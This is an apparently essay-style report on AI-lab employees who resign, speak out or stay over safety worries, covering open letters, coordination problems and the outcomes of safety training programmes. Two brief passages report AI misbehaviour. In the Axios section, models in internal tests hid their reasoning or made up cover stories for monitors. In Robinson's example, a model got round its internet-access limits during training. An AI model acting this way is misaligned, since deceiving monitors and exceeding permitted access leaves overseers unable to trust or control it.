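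Nobody can observe how the AI race would have gone without Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith tried to imagine it before he joined the company and liked it less than the real one. Zarkesh made a similar comparison after leaving and reached the opposite conclusion. Both knew the subject well, and each man's conclusion made his career decision easier to live with.

Zarkesh's surroundings also changed. He wrote that he only understood how much his own motives were shaping his reasoning after he left, because his intelligent, well-meaning colleagues had shared many of his biases. Over the next three months, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists. He may have replaced his former colleagues' biases with those of the people he was now talking to. His growing certainty is therefore weak evidence that his argument is right, though this doesn't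 make the argument wrong.

Faisal, citing Business Insider, reported that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. Companies often refuse to discuss former employees, so declining to comment does not amount to an admission.

### What held them and what released them

Zarkesh's main obstacle seems to have been his belief in Anthropic, though he was able to leave without giving it up completely. By his own account, he had reservations about the company when he resigned and became much surer of them afterwards. Readers of his letter may therefore think he was more certain when he quit than he was. An engineer who waits to feel as sure as he does now could wait a very long time.

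Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to build up much he would lose by leaving, and he had OpenAI shares to fall back on. He had also worked at both companies, so he could no longer tell himself that moving to the more careful one would solve the problem. It is less clear why he didn't leave earlier, during his years at OpenAI. He has said that many people there had not grasped how much was at stake, but he has not said when he grasped it himself.

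Sharma left the kind of safety job that many people in the safety community would love to have. He felt he had finished what he came to do, and he had a second vocation to pursue. Leaving was probably easier because he was not asking another safety employer to hire him. This makes his case a poor guide for an engineer who wants to keep working on AI risk and needs somewhere to do it.

None of the three left for a safety job that was ready for them. A nonprofit that wants to recruit someone like Coxon has to wait while he recovers from the publicity and decides what he wants to do. An employee with less money might not be able to take that time.

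All three also left before the listing, even though staying a few more months would have made them richer. So an expected windfall doesn't keep everyone from leaving, though people who stay for the money rarely say so.

### The price of leaving in public

Sharma and Coxon were both surprised by how many people paid attention to them. Publicity is harder to predict than the loss of unvested shares, which an engineer can calculate before she resigns. A farewell note she writes for her colleagues might put her in the news by that evening.

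She also can't be sure which kind of statement will protect her. Journalists laughed at Sharma because he was vague and gentle. Coxon was blunt and clear, and he became so well known that a careless remark at a university made news around the world. Zarkesh waited three months, addressed his former colleagues and praised much of their work. Reports on his letter dealt mainly with his argument. His tone may have helped, but his claim was also much less dramatic than Coxon's, and by December critical former employees were less of a novelty.

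Publicity also helped Coxon. He wanted political action, and within a month he had a senator's support and a chance to testify. He would almost certainly have gotten neither if he had resigned quietly. Someone who wants to do technical research has less use for an audience of 100 million, and the attention might bring her almost nothing but trouble. She can avoid most of it by leaving without a statement, if she is willing to let her colleagues and the public guess why she left.

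## Employees who stay and speak publicly

Some people at frontier AI companies have publicly said much of what Coxon said when he resigned, and have kept their jobs. In Hirschman's terms, they chose voice over exit. Being free to speak could make an engineer more willing to leave, because she may discover that her colleagues share her fears, but it could also make her more comfortable staying, because she no longer has to resign to be heard.

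### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

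The employees behind the open letter wanted the world to be able to slow AI development later, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet. The blogger thezvi stressed this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but some news reports omitted it. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

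The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatures (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere, including at Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Fortune (2026), and the programmer and blogger Willison put it at 1,324 in early August.

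The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduced, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of staff that LinkedIn showed for each company.

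| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 per cent |

The share at Google DeepMind is probably lower than this, because the 199 signatures include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the staff figure seems to cover only Google DeepMind.

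In November 2023, 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. About 3 per cent signed the July 2026 letter on its first day. Employees evidently felt much less pressure to sign the second letter, even though senior managers had done so. Each signature is therefore better evidence of what the signer believed, but little can be inferred about the thousands who did not sign, since they may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter.

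### What people agreed to

People with different views signed the same text. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI could do more harm than good if governments did it badly, but signed because he would rather governments planned it than improvised. But David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

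Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too soft. Its opening sentence described a good outcome from AI as "not guaranteed", although experts disagreed over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi agreed that the wording was soft, but thought a stronger letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The organisers got more than a thousand names by asking for something people could support without agreeing about the danger, so signing it is only weak evidence of how worried someone was.

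Others suspected the signatories of wanting regulation that would protect their companies, or of exaggerating how powerful their products were. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suspected that some critics were afraid, because it would be disturbing if people inside the companies really believed things were this serious. He was defending a letter he had signed, and he knew only some of the other signatories.

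Some of the comments are hard to read as marketing. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now "I kind of wish it was harder". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. He seems to be the only one of the 70 public commenters who blamed his own employer specifically. Most of the others blamed competition between companies or countries.

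More than a hundred OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, but that letter criticised how AI companies treated their staff, and OpenAI did not endorse it. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on launch day, 267, also withheld their names. Many of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

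### Hubinger and Marks reply to Coxon

Evan Hubinger, who had signed the July letter, leads work at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). When Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence".

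Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would get ahead. He added that researchers could nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but had no reliable way to align them.

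Both men agreed that the danger was real and that Anthropic had not solved the problem. Hubinger did not endorse Coxon's main accusation, that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc reads the exchange as a disagreement over one argument, that a company which stops will hand the lead to whoever worries least. In her view, Coxon decided this was no longer a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger decided it was.

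Hubinger does not seem to have suffered for his reply, since Axios still described him as the company's alignment lead in late November. But his case is weak evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, he and Hubinger were agreeing with their bosses. They also work on safety, so a public warning that nobody has solved alignment is an argument for their own research. An engineer in pretraining who said the same thing would be criticising her colleagues' work.

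### What employees told Axios anonymously

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Mills (2026) reported deeper divisions inside Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. They said that in internal tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

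Employees who knew the risks of releasing these models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage.

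None of these sources gave their name. Hubinger and Marks had said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, but people who thought their own executives were out of touch would say so only anonymously. Employees may feel safer criticising the AI race than their own bosses. However, Mills's sources were also describing unreleased models, which are presumably confidential, so they had a reason to stay anonymous even if their managers welcomed criticism. Two dozen people, some of them outsiders, are also too small a sample to show how common these views are at two companies with roughly 16,000 staff in total listed on LinkedIn.

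Not all employees who dissent want more caution. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described an earlier Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the reporting.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had caused it. Staff who had been calling for caution might take some credit, but nobody outside the company knows how much the internal arguments mattered. The Axios report can't have prompted the decision, because it quoted Anthropic's spokesperson already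 mentioning a pretraining delay.

During the delay, dozens of capabilities engineers moved to teams working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. A worried engineer at Anthropic could therefore switch to safety work without resigning, at least while the company keeps those teams and lets her stay on one.

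### Quitting only if others would

In 2025, contributors to the forum LessWrong argued about whether AI company employees who favoured a ban on the most powerful AI should say so in public. One contributor, who did capabilities work at Anthropic, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and was about 70 per cent confident that a decades-long halt to capabilities progress would be an improvement. The researcher often said such things inside Anthropic and felt little social penalty for it, but did not expect the same at other companies.

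This is one person's experience, and people who suffered for dissenting would be less likely to describe it on a public forum. But at least one capabilities researcher could disagree openly and still stay. The researcher stayed because they thought Anthropic in particular should have more influence, and they accepted the downside that their work sped up AI. They said they would "probably quit for decision theory reasons" if large fractions of people at other companies felt the same way.

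Suppose an engineer at Anthropic believes that one resignation would change little, so she imagines deciding for everyone there who thinks as she does. She scores each outcome for the world from 0 to 10.

| | Like-minded staff at other companies stay | Like-minded staff at other companies quit |
|---|---|---|
| Her group stays | 4 | 6 |
| Her group quits | 2 | 8 |

She prefers to do what the others do. If they stay, quitting would put less careful companies ahead and lower the score from 4 to 2. If they quit, quitting too would slow the whole race and raise the score from 6 to 8. If *p* is the probability that the others quit, quitting is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and staying is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so quitting is better when *p* is above one half.

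If staff elsewhere rate the outcomes similarly, both groups can stay for years, each waiting for the other to leave, even though everyone would prefer that they all left. This coordination problem is similar to the one in Granovetter's threshold model.

The researcher may have meant a harder problem, because the comment also mentioned playing against "defect-bot", the game theory name for a player who always betrays its partner. Suppose the engineer thinks the best outcome is for other companies to lose their worried staff while Anthropic keeps its own and gets far ahead. The 6 in her table then becomes a 9, and she prefers to stay whatever the others do. If the others think the same about their own companies, everyone stays and the score is 4, when it could have been 8.

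She might still quit if she thought the others reasoned so much like her that they would reach the same decision. Then she would be choosing between everyone staying (4) and everyone quitting (8). This reasoning is probably what the researcher meant by "decision theory reasons". She would have to believe that people elsewhere make decisions as she does, not just that they are afraid. The researcher did not think this was true of any significant group at another company.

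"Pacing the Frontier" provided some information that the researcher lacked in 2025. On the first day, 601 people outside Anthropic signed it. But only about 3 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed, and none of them promised to resign if others did.

Employees could make a conditional pledge to leave if, say, a fifth of the technical staff at each of three companies made the same promise, so that nobody had to quit alone. A trusted outsider would probably have to keep the names secret until enough people had signed. Some people would still break the promise, especially those with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

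### Mistaking silence for agreement

Pluralistic ignorance arises when most people in a group privately doubt something but each takes the others' silence for agreement. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Many went along with the drinking partly because they believed everyone else liked it.

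The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose 60 of 100 engineers privately think the company is moving too fast, but only five say so. Each of the other 55 hears five critics, concludes that she is in a small minority, and keeps quiet. Her silence helps convince the others that they are in a minority too, so the pattern can continue without anyone being threatened.

A former OpenAI researcher in the LessWrong discussion said he had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while he worked there, although in hindsight he often could not name anything worth being afraid of. For a time he hardly minded whether he left, but he was still scared of doing something that might get him fired.

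A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave a more deliberate reason for keeping quiet in public. He did not expect his company to fire people for honest opinions, but he worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He recommended arguing inside the company instead. That could work for each person who tries it, but then staff at other companies, politicians and the public never find out how many people are worried. Another participant replied that researchers who talk only about their technical work on podcasts give listeners the impression that scientists have things under control.

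Some of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" hoped to correct such impressions. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that it would help to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Google and OpenAI staff had the same purpose in an earlier letter about military AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. That strategy would work only "if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

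The July letter surprised people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic about how governments and companies would handle AI, largely because of it. In 2025, the Google DeepMind researcher said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees of AI companies spoke up for a far stronger message than the letter's, that governments should shut down every AI company, including their own. No one knows yet how many people would sign that.

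A letter can also correct a mistaken impression only about support for its requests. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped that people at every company would see that all the others also "think we need to slow this down". But signing the letter did not mean agreeing with that, and Hadfield, who also signed, did not think the pace was dangerous yet.

People can read too much or too little support into the number of signatures. A worried engineer at Anthropic could see the 546 signatories as allies, or focus on the about 5,000 colleagues who had not signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad that the letter was "consensus across labs", although about 4 per cent of the staff in Trask's count had signed it. He may have been thinking of the companies' leaders.

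An anonymous survey would be a better test. A company could ask its engineers whether they think it is moving too fast, and what share of their colleagues they expect to say yes. If 60 per cent say yes but the average guess is 15 per cent, engineers are underestimating the share of colleagues who think so by 45 points. If the average guess rises to 40 per cent after an open letter while opinions stay the same, the letter has removed more than half of that error.

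### Does being able to speak keep people in their jobs?

An engineer who speaks openly may find leaving easier. She learns who agrees with her, and she may get to know people at safety organisations who could hire her. Once she has said publicly that the race is reckless, she may find it harder to justify taking part in it. Coxon signed the July letter six weeks before he resigned, and Joe Benton quit within days of him. But both may already have been thinking about leaving.

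Speaking publicly can also relieve the discomfort that would otherwise push an engineer to leave. She has done something about the danger, her employer has treated her well, and she can tell critics in the safety community that she isn't hiding anything. Carlsmith said that losing his freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave Anthropic. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought safety researchers should leave a company that stopped them from calling the race insane, but suggested they could probably keep working at Anthropic, because Hubinger could say such things there. A company that tolerates dissent has an advantage in recruiting and keeping worried staff who think this way.

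These examples slightly favour the second explanation, because the people in them said that freedom to speak affected where they would work. Nobody has said publicly that speaking out while employed enabled them to leave. But the examples come from a few people who write about their reasons more openly than most.

Counting how many of the letter's signatories resign would not show whether signing led them to leave. SignalFire found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's earlier hires were still there after two years, so roughly one in ten left each year. At that rate, about 55 of the 533 Anthropic employees on the launch-day list would leave within a year even if signing had no effect. If 80 left, the extra resignations might be because worried people are more likely both to sign and to resign. Anthropic's stock market listing also changed the financial cost of leaving.

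A more informative study would compare equally worried engineers with similar amounts of unvested stock at two companies, after only one of the companies starts to allow public criticism. Resignations at that company should rise relative to the other if freedom to speak makes leaving easier, and fall if it makes staying more comfortable. Researchers would need to measure how worried the engineers were before the rules changed, because talking to colleagues could make them more or less afraid. They would also need to record where people went, since only some would leave for safety work.

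The total could still hide both effects. Some engineers might resign after discovering that their colleagues agree with them, while others stay because they can say what they think. Interviews could help separate the two groups. Researchers could ask people who left whether they had known of colleagues who felt the same, and people who stayed whether they would resign if their company told them to stop speaking publicly.

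## Where people who left have gone, and what training programmes report

This table lists people who left OpenAI in 2024 or later and publicly gave safety or ethical concerns as a reason. It includes the best-known cases but is not complete.

| | Role at OpenAI | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Interpretability researcher | February 2024 | Not confirmed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit |
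| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI | October 2024 | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies |
| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher | November 2024 | Independent research |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher | November 2024 | Independent writing and research |
| Zoë Hitzig | Research scientist | February 2026 | Not confirmed |
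| Caitlin Kalinowski | Head of robotics | March 2026 | Not confirmed |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of safety reports | October 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Vie McCoy | Researcher | December 2026 | Own project |

Of the six whose next step is clear, only Leike joined another frontier AI company. Kokotajlo and Brundage founded nonprofits, McCoy chose a personal project, and Adler and Ngo started working independently. None of the six took a job at an existing nonprofit or in government, and none left the field. Jade Leung moved from OpenAI to the UK government, but that was in 2023.

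This makes the list a poor guide for an ordinary engineer. Someone who founds an organisation or makes a living from writing needs savings, donors or a reputation, and most people on the list had at least one before they resigned.

They also did different work from hers. At least seven of the ten worked on safety, governance or policy, and none of them is famous for making language models more capable. The closest case is Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI. He then moved to Anthropic, and explained himself publicly only when he left Anthropic.

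### What Hitzig, Robinson and McCoy objected to

Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay on 11 February 2026, two days after Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had given it an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and keep them from influencing the model's answers, but Hitzig thought the company would soon have strong financial reasons to break those promises. She compared its path to Facebook's.

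The people who left in those months had different concerns, although Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* treated their departures as a single wave of alarm about safety, ethics and speed. Someone who objects to adverts could be happy at a company that doesn't sell them, while someone who fears extinction may not want to help any company build more powerful models. Kalinowski's case differs from both, as she resigned amid OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon and still expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team", according to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI*.

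Robinson complained about how OpenAI handles danger. He had worked there for more than three years and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes. He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages severe risks from its models.

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and then fixing the faults that appear in use. He argued that trial and error makes occasional failures almost certain, and that each failure could do more harm as models become more capable. In one of his examples, a model got round the limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. He wanted AI companies to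 learn from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers add layers of protection so that one mistake doesn't become a disaster.

According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. The company had lost its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, and had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

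Robinson admitted that his announcement had become "something of a cliché" and said he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". If resignations spread as signatures do in Granovetter's model, each departure makes the next one easier, and someone who would never have left first might leave after nine others had. But OpenAI also had several serious safety incidents in 2026, so people may have been reacting to those rather than to one another.

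McCoy announced their resignation from OpenAI on 4 December 2026, fearing that people might survive and even prosper under AI but permanently lose the ability to govern themselves. McCoy summarised this fear as "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", according to *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026). People in the field use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. McCoy planned to "pursue Coevolution full-time", which seems to be McCoy's own project.

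### Who is missing from the list

The table omits anyone who left quietly, and those people probably went to different places. Explaining a resignation in public helps someone who is starting a nonprofit or a newsletter much more than someone who is moving to another company, who may annoy both the old employer and the new one by doing so. The table therefore probably overstates the share of people who set up on their own and understates the share who went to a competitor.

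The departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 fit this pattern. Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered his resignation the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune (2025) reported that Adler, who revealed his departure two months after leaving, called the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble.

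Most of their colleagues drew far less attention. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August of that year, including the co-founder John Schulman, Todor Markov and Jeffrey Wu. Markov and Schulman both went to Anthropic. Schulman left to concentrate on alignment, but he said that a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He doesn't qualify for the table because he made no complaint.

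Ilya Sutskever doesn't qualify either, because he left OpenAI with a friendly statement. He resigned in the same week as Leike and soon founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Adding just Markov and Schulman to the count would bring the moves to Anthropic to three, equal to the number of people in the table who started something of their own.

The list also leaves out people who applied for safety jobs, were turned down and stayed at OpenAI, because people rarely write publicly about that.

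### What the training programmes report

Several organisations that train people for safety work publish figures on what their participants do afterwards. MATS is a research fellowship that pairs about 120 fellows at a time with experienced mentors. ARENA runs a five-week course in London on the machine learning skills that technical safety researchers use. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety and related subjects, and 80,000 Hours gives individual careers advice.

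| | People covered | Response rate | Share in safety work | Share at frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni | 46 per cent | 78 per cent | Not given separately |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 alumni | Not given | 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on cohort | No usable figure |
| ARENA, January to February 2026 | 29 participants | 100 per cent | One, part-time | Not given |
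| ARENA, May to June 2026 | 26 participants | 100 per cent | Six had jobs to start within four months | Not given |
| BlueDot Impact | Graduates, number not given | Not given | 25 per cent in "impactful roles" within six months | "Hundreds" of people, including some in government |

ARENA surveys participants on the last day of its course, so everyone answers, but that is too early to learn much about their careers. Six of the 26 people who finished the summer 2026 course had full-time safety jobs lined up, but ARENA notes that all six had confirmed them before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of the course. ARENA called the results "an exceptional return", though only those two hiring processes clearly depended on the course.

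Few of ARENA's participants resemble engineers at frontier AI companies. Of the 26 participants, eight already worked in AI safety or held fellowships in it, eight were doctoral students, and only one was working as a software engineer when the course began. ARENA reports that seven of the 29 people on the previous course were software engineers, but doesn't say whether any came from a frontier AI company. At the end of that course, four participants were in hiring processes and 24 were applying for full-time jobs or planning to.

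BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 7,000 people and that hundreds of its graduates now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. The second figure combines two frontier AI companies with a government body, and it doesn't show how many of the graduates at the companies do safety work. It would include a graduate who joined Anthropic to train larger models, even though many critics in the safety community would consider her move a loss.

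MATS exists to produce safety researchers, but it reports that three of its early alumni said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two combined it with alignment work.

80,000 Hours shows prospective clients testimonials for its advice service. One client said their adviser introduced them to the chief of staff at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had just advertised a job the client had missed. The client had the job within a few weeks. This shows how an adviser can help, but not how often that happens.

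The frontier-company column in MATS's 2025 survey makes little sense as a count of employees. Added up across cohorts, the survey's figures would put about 81 per cent of 106 alumni at a frontier lab and about 95 per cent at an AI safety organisation, so at least three-quarters would have to be at both. MATS doesn't define the column. It warns that respondents were mostly its more engaged and successful alumni, and suggests reading the survey as an upper bound on what the programme achieves.

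### How much the missing answers matter

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship or independently. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46 per cent. This means about 85 of the roughly 157 alumni did not reply, and their answers could have changed the result.

The share of all alumni in safety work is *rs* + (1 − *r*)*x*, where *r* is the fraction of alumni who replied (0.46), *s* is the share of repliers in safety work (0.78), and *x* is the share of non-repliers in safety work.

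| Non-respondents in safety work | All alumni in safety work |
|---|---|
| None | 36 per cent |
| 39 per cent, half the rate among respondents | 57 per cent |
| 78 per cent, the same rate as respondents | 78 per cent |
| All | 90 per cent |

The true figure could be anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent, though neither extreme is plausible. The headline figure of 78 per cent is right only if the people who didn't answer the survey were doing as well as those who did. People who have given up on safety research have less reason to answer a survey about their safety careers, so the true figure is more likely to be below 78 per cent than above it.

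The uncertainty is greater still for capabilities work. One of the 72 respondents (1.4 per cent) reported doing it. If all of the other 85 had been doing it too, the share would have been 55 per cent. The true share is surely far lower, but the survey alone can't rule out 10 or 15 per cent. MATS could settle much of this by looking up where its alumni work, and in 2024 it said it was doing so.

In later recruitment material, MATS told applicants that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In another advertisement for the same programme, it applied the figure only to alumni who finished before 2025, leaving out the newest, who have had the least time to find work.

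"Working in safety" also covers very different situations. MATS followed up with fellows who had continued their research in its spring 2024 extension phase, and reported that 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only 6 per cent had jobs at technical safety organisations, which is the more relevant figure for an engineer who wants to replace a salary. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were pursuing doctorates, and 17 per cent had not found employment by December 2024.

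### Would they have got there anyway?

Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 of these programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She found that BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, published its 25 per cent figure without defining an impactful role or saying how many graduates it counted.

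She argued that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have found such a job without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. The second condition applies the replaceability argument to safety jobs. 80,000 Hours was the only organisation she found that came close to meeting it. In 15 cases, its headhunting had led an employer to hire someone it was not otherwise considering.

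On the first condition, she pointed out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have become safety researchers anyway, so MATS's results may partly reflect whom it admits.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster. Some alumni credit it with more. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which he founded, would not exist without MATS. If he is right, one fellow's organisation could matter more than the average result for everyone else in his cohort, and a placement rate would not show this.

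Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who narrowly missed out. Programmes score applicants, and those just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally able. If 60 per cent of those just above it worked in AI safety 18 months later, against 45 per cent of those just below, the programme's effect would be about 15 percentage points, not 60. Researchers could find most of the outcomes on public profiles, so non-response would be a much smaller problem.

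The cohorts are too small for most programmes to do this alone. The method also measures the effect on borderline applicants, but someone who works with the training programme ML4Good said its courses exist mostly for the best three participants in each group. Thomas-Walters answered that the best people are the most likely to succeed without help. She has a point about getting hired, but it applies less well to Hobbhahn, who says the programme led to a new organisation.

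Even a good result from such a study would be indirect evidence about engineers at frontier AI companies. They already have the technical skills that ARENA teaches and, unlike doctoral students, would have to give up a large salary and unvested shares.

### How many safety jobs there are

A worried engineer might stay at her company simply because nobody has offered her a safety job. If so, we don't need her colleagues or her shares to explain why she stays.

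An interview with Dewi Erwan, who helped to build BlueDot Impact, gives an estimate of two to three thousand people working full-time on "trying to make AI go well". The estimate, which BlueDot published in October 2026, is rough and counts people in work, not vacancies. BlueDot trains people for the field, so it has an interest in the interview's argument that the field is short of talent.

Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026. The whole field employs only about 2,000 to 3,000 people. If it grew by a quarter, it would add 500 to 750 posts, or at best about three for every eight fellows. This overstates the competition, because some fellows already have jobs, some return to their degrees and some complete more than one programme.

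Places on the programmes are scarce too. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 from about 2,200 applicants, or roughly one in 18. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer course, up from about 370 for the previous course, and 27 people started. One person can apply to both, so the totals overlap.

One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had been applying "for years now" for any safety job that fitted their circumstances. They had tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful.

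But most of this competition is among people at the start of their careers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. With so few supervisors, organisations hire very selectively and turn away promising people. MATS also thought AI was raising the standard for new staff, because it could do more of the simpler work.

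An experienced engineer from a frontier AI company may face much less competition than a new graduate, because she could build the systems that researchers need for their experiments and few applicants have worked on the most capable models. However, being senior in pretraining doesn't make her senior in safety research. An organisation that most needs someone to choose research questions and supervise others may see her as another person who needs a mentor.

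None of the six leavers in the table took a job at an existing nonprofit, but that doesn't settle the matter, because people as prominent as Kokotajlo and Brundage could probably have had one. They seem to have wanted to run something themselves.

AI companies also offer safety jobs, and they can create new ones quickly. When Anthropic moved capabilities engineers to safety teams during its training delay, those engineers didn't have to compete with 2,000 fellows or find a nonprofit with money to hire them.

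Thomas-Walters wrote that she had not seen a public test of whether the field is short of good candidates or of jobs for them. She suggested measuring how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, and how many people apply for each. Until someone does this, a shortage of jobs is a good explanation of why many junior people can't get into safety work, but a weaker one of why senior engineers stay where they are.

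### Staff retention and moves between companies

The most widely quoted retention figures, 80 per cent after two years at Anthropic and 67 per cent at OpenAI, come from the investment firm SignalFire. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11 per cent a year of those it hired from 2021 to early 2023, and OpenAI about 18 per cent.

The gap could have causes other than safety. The two years after those hires included the attempt to remove Sam Altman and, for many of the hires, the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. Engineers were also far more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and SignalFire's ratio for Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Safety may have been one reason, but Anthropic was also growing fast and had many jobs to offer. Some people will have moved for the research, the pay or a better manager.

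The figures also predate most of the rise in Anthropic's share price. An engineer who left in 2024 gave up much less than one who resigned in the week of the November 2026 listing, so retention could be higher in 2026 even if staff feel the same about the company.

SignalFire's numbers don't separate capabilities staff from safety staff, or record which kind of work people did next. A researcher who left OpenAI's pretraining team for Anthropic's pretraining team counts the same as one who left to work on alignment.

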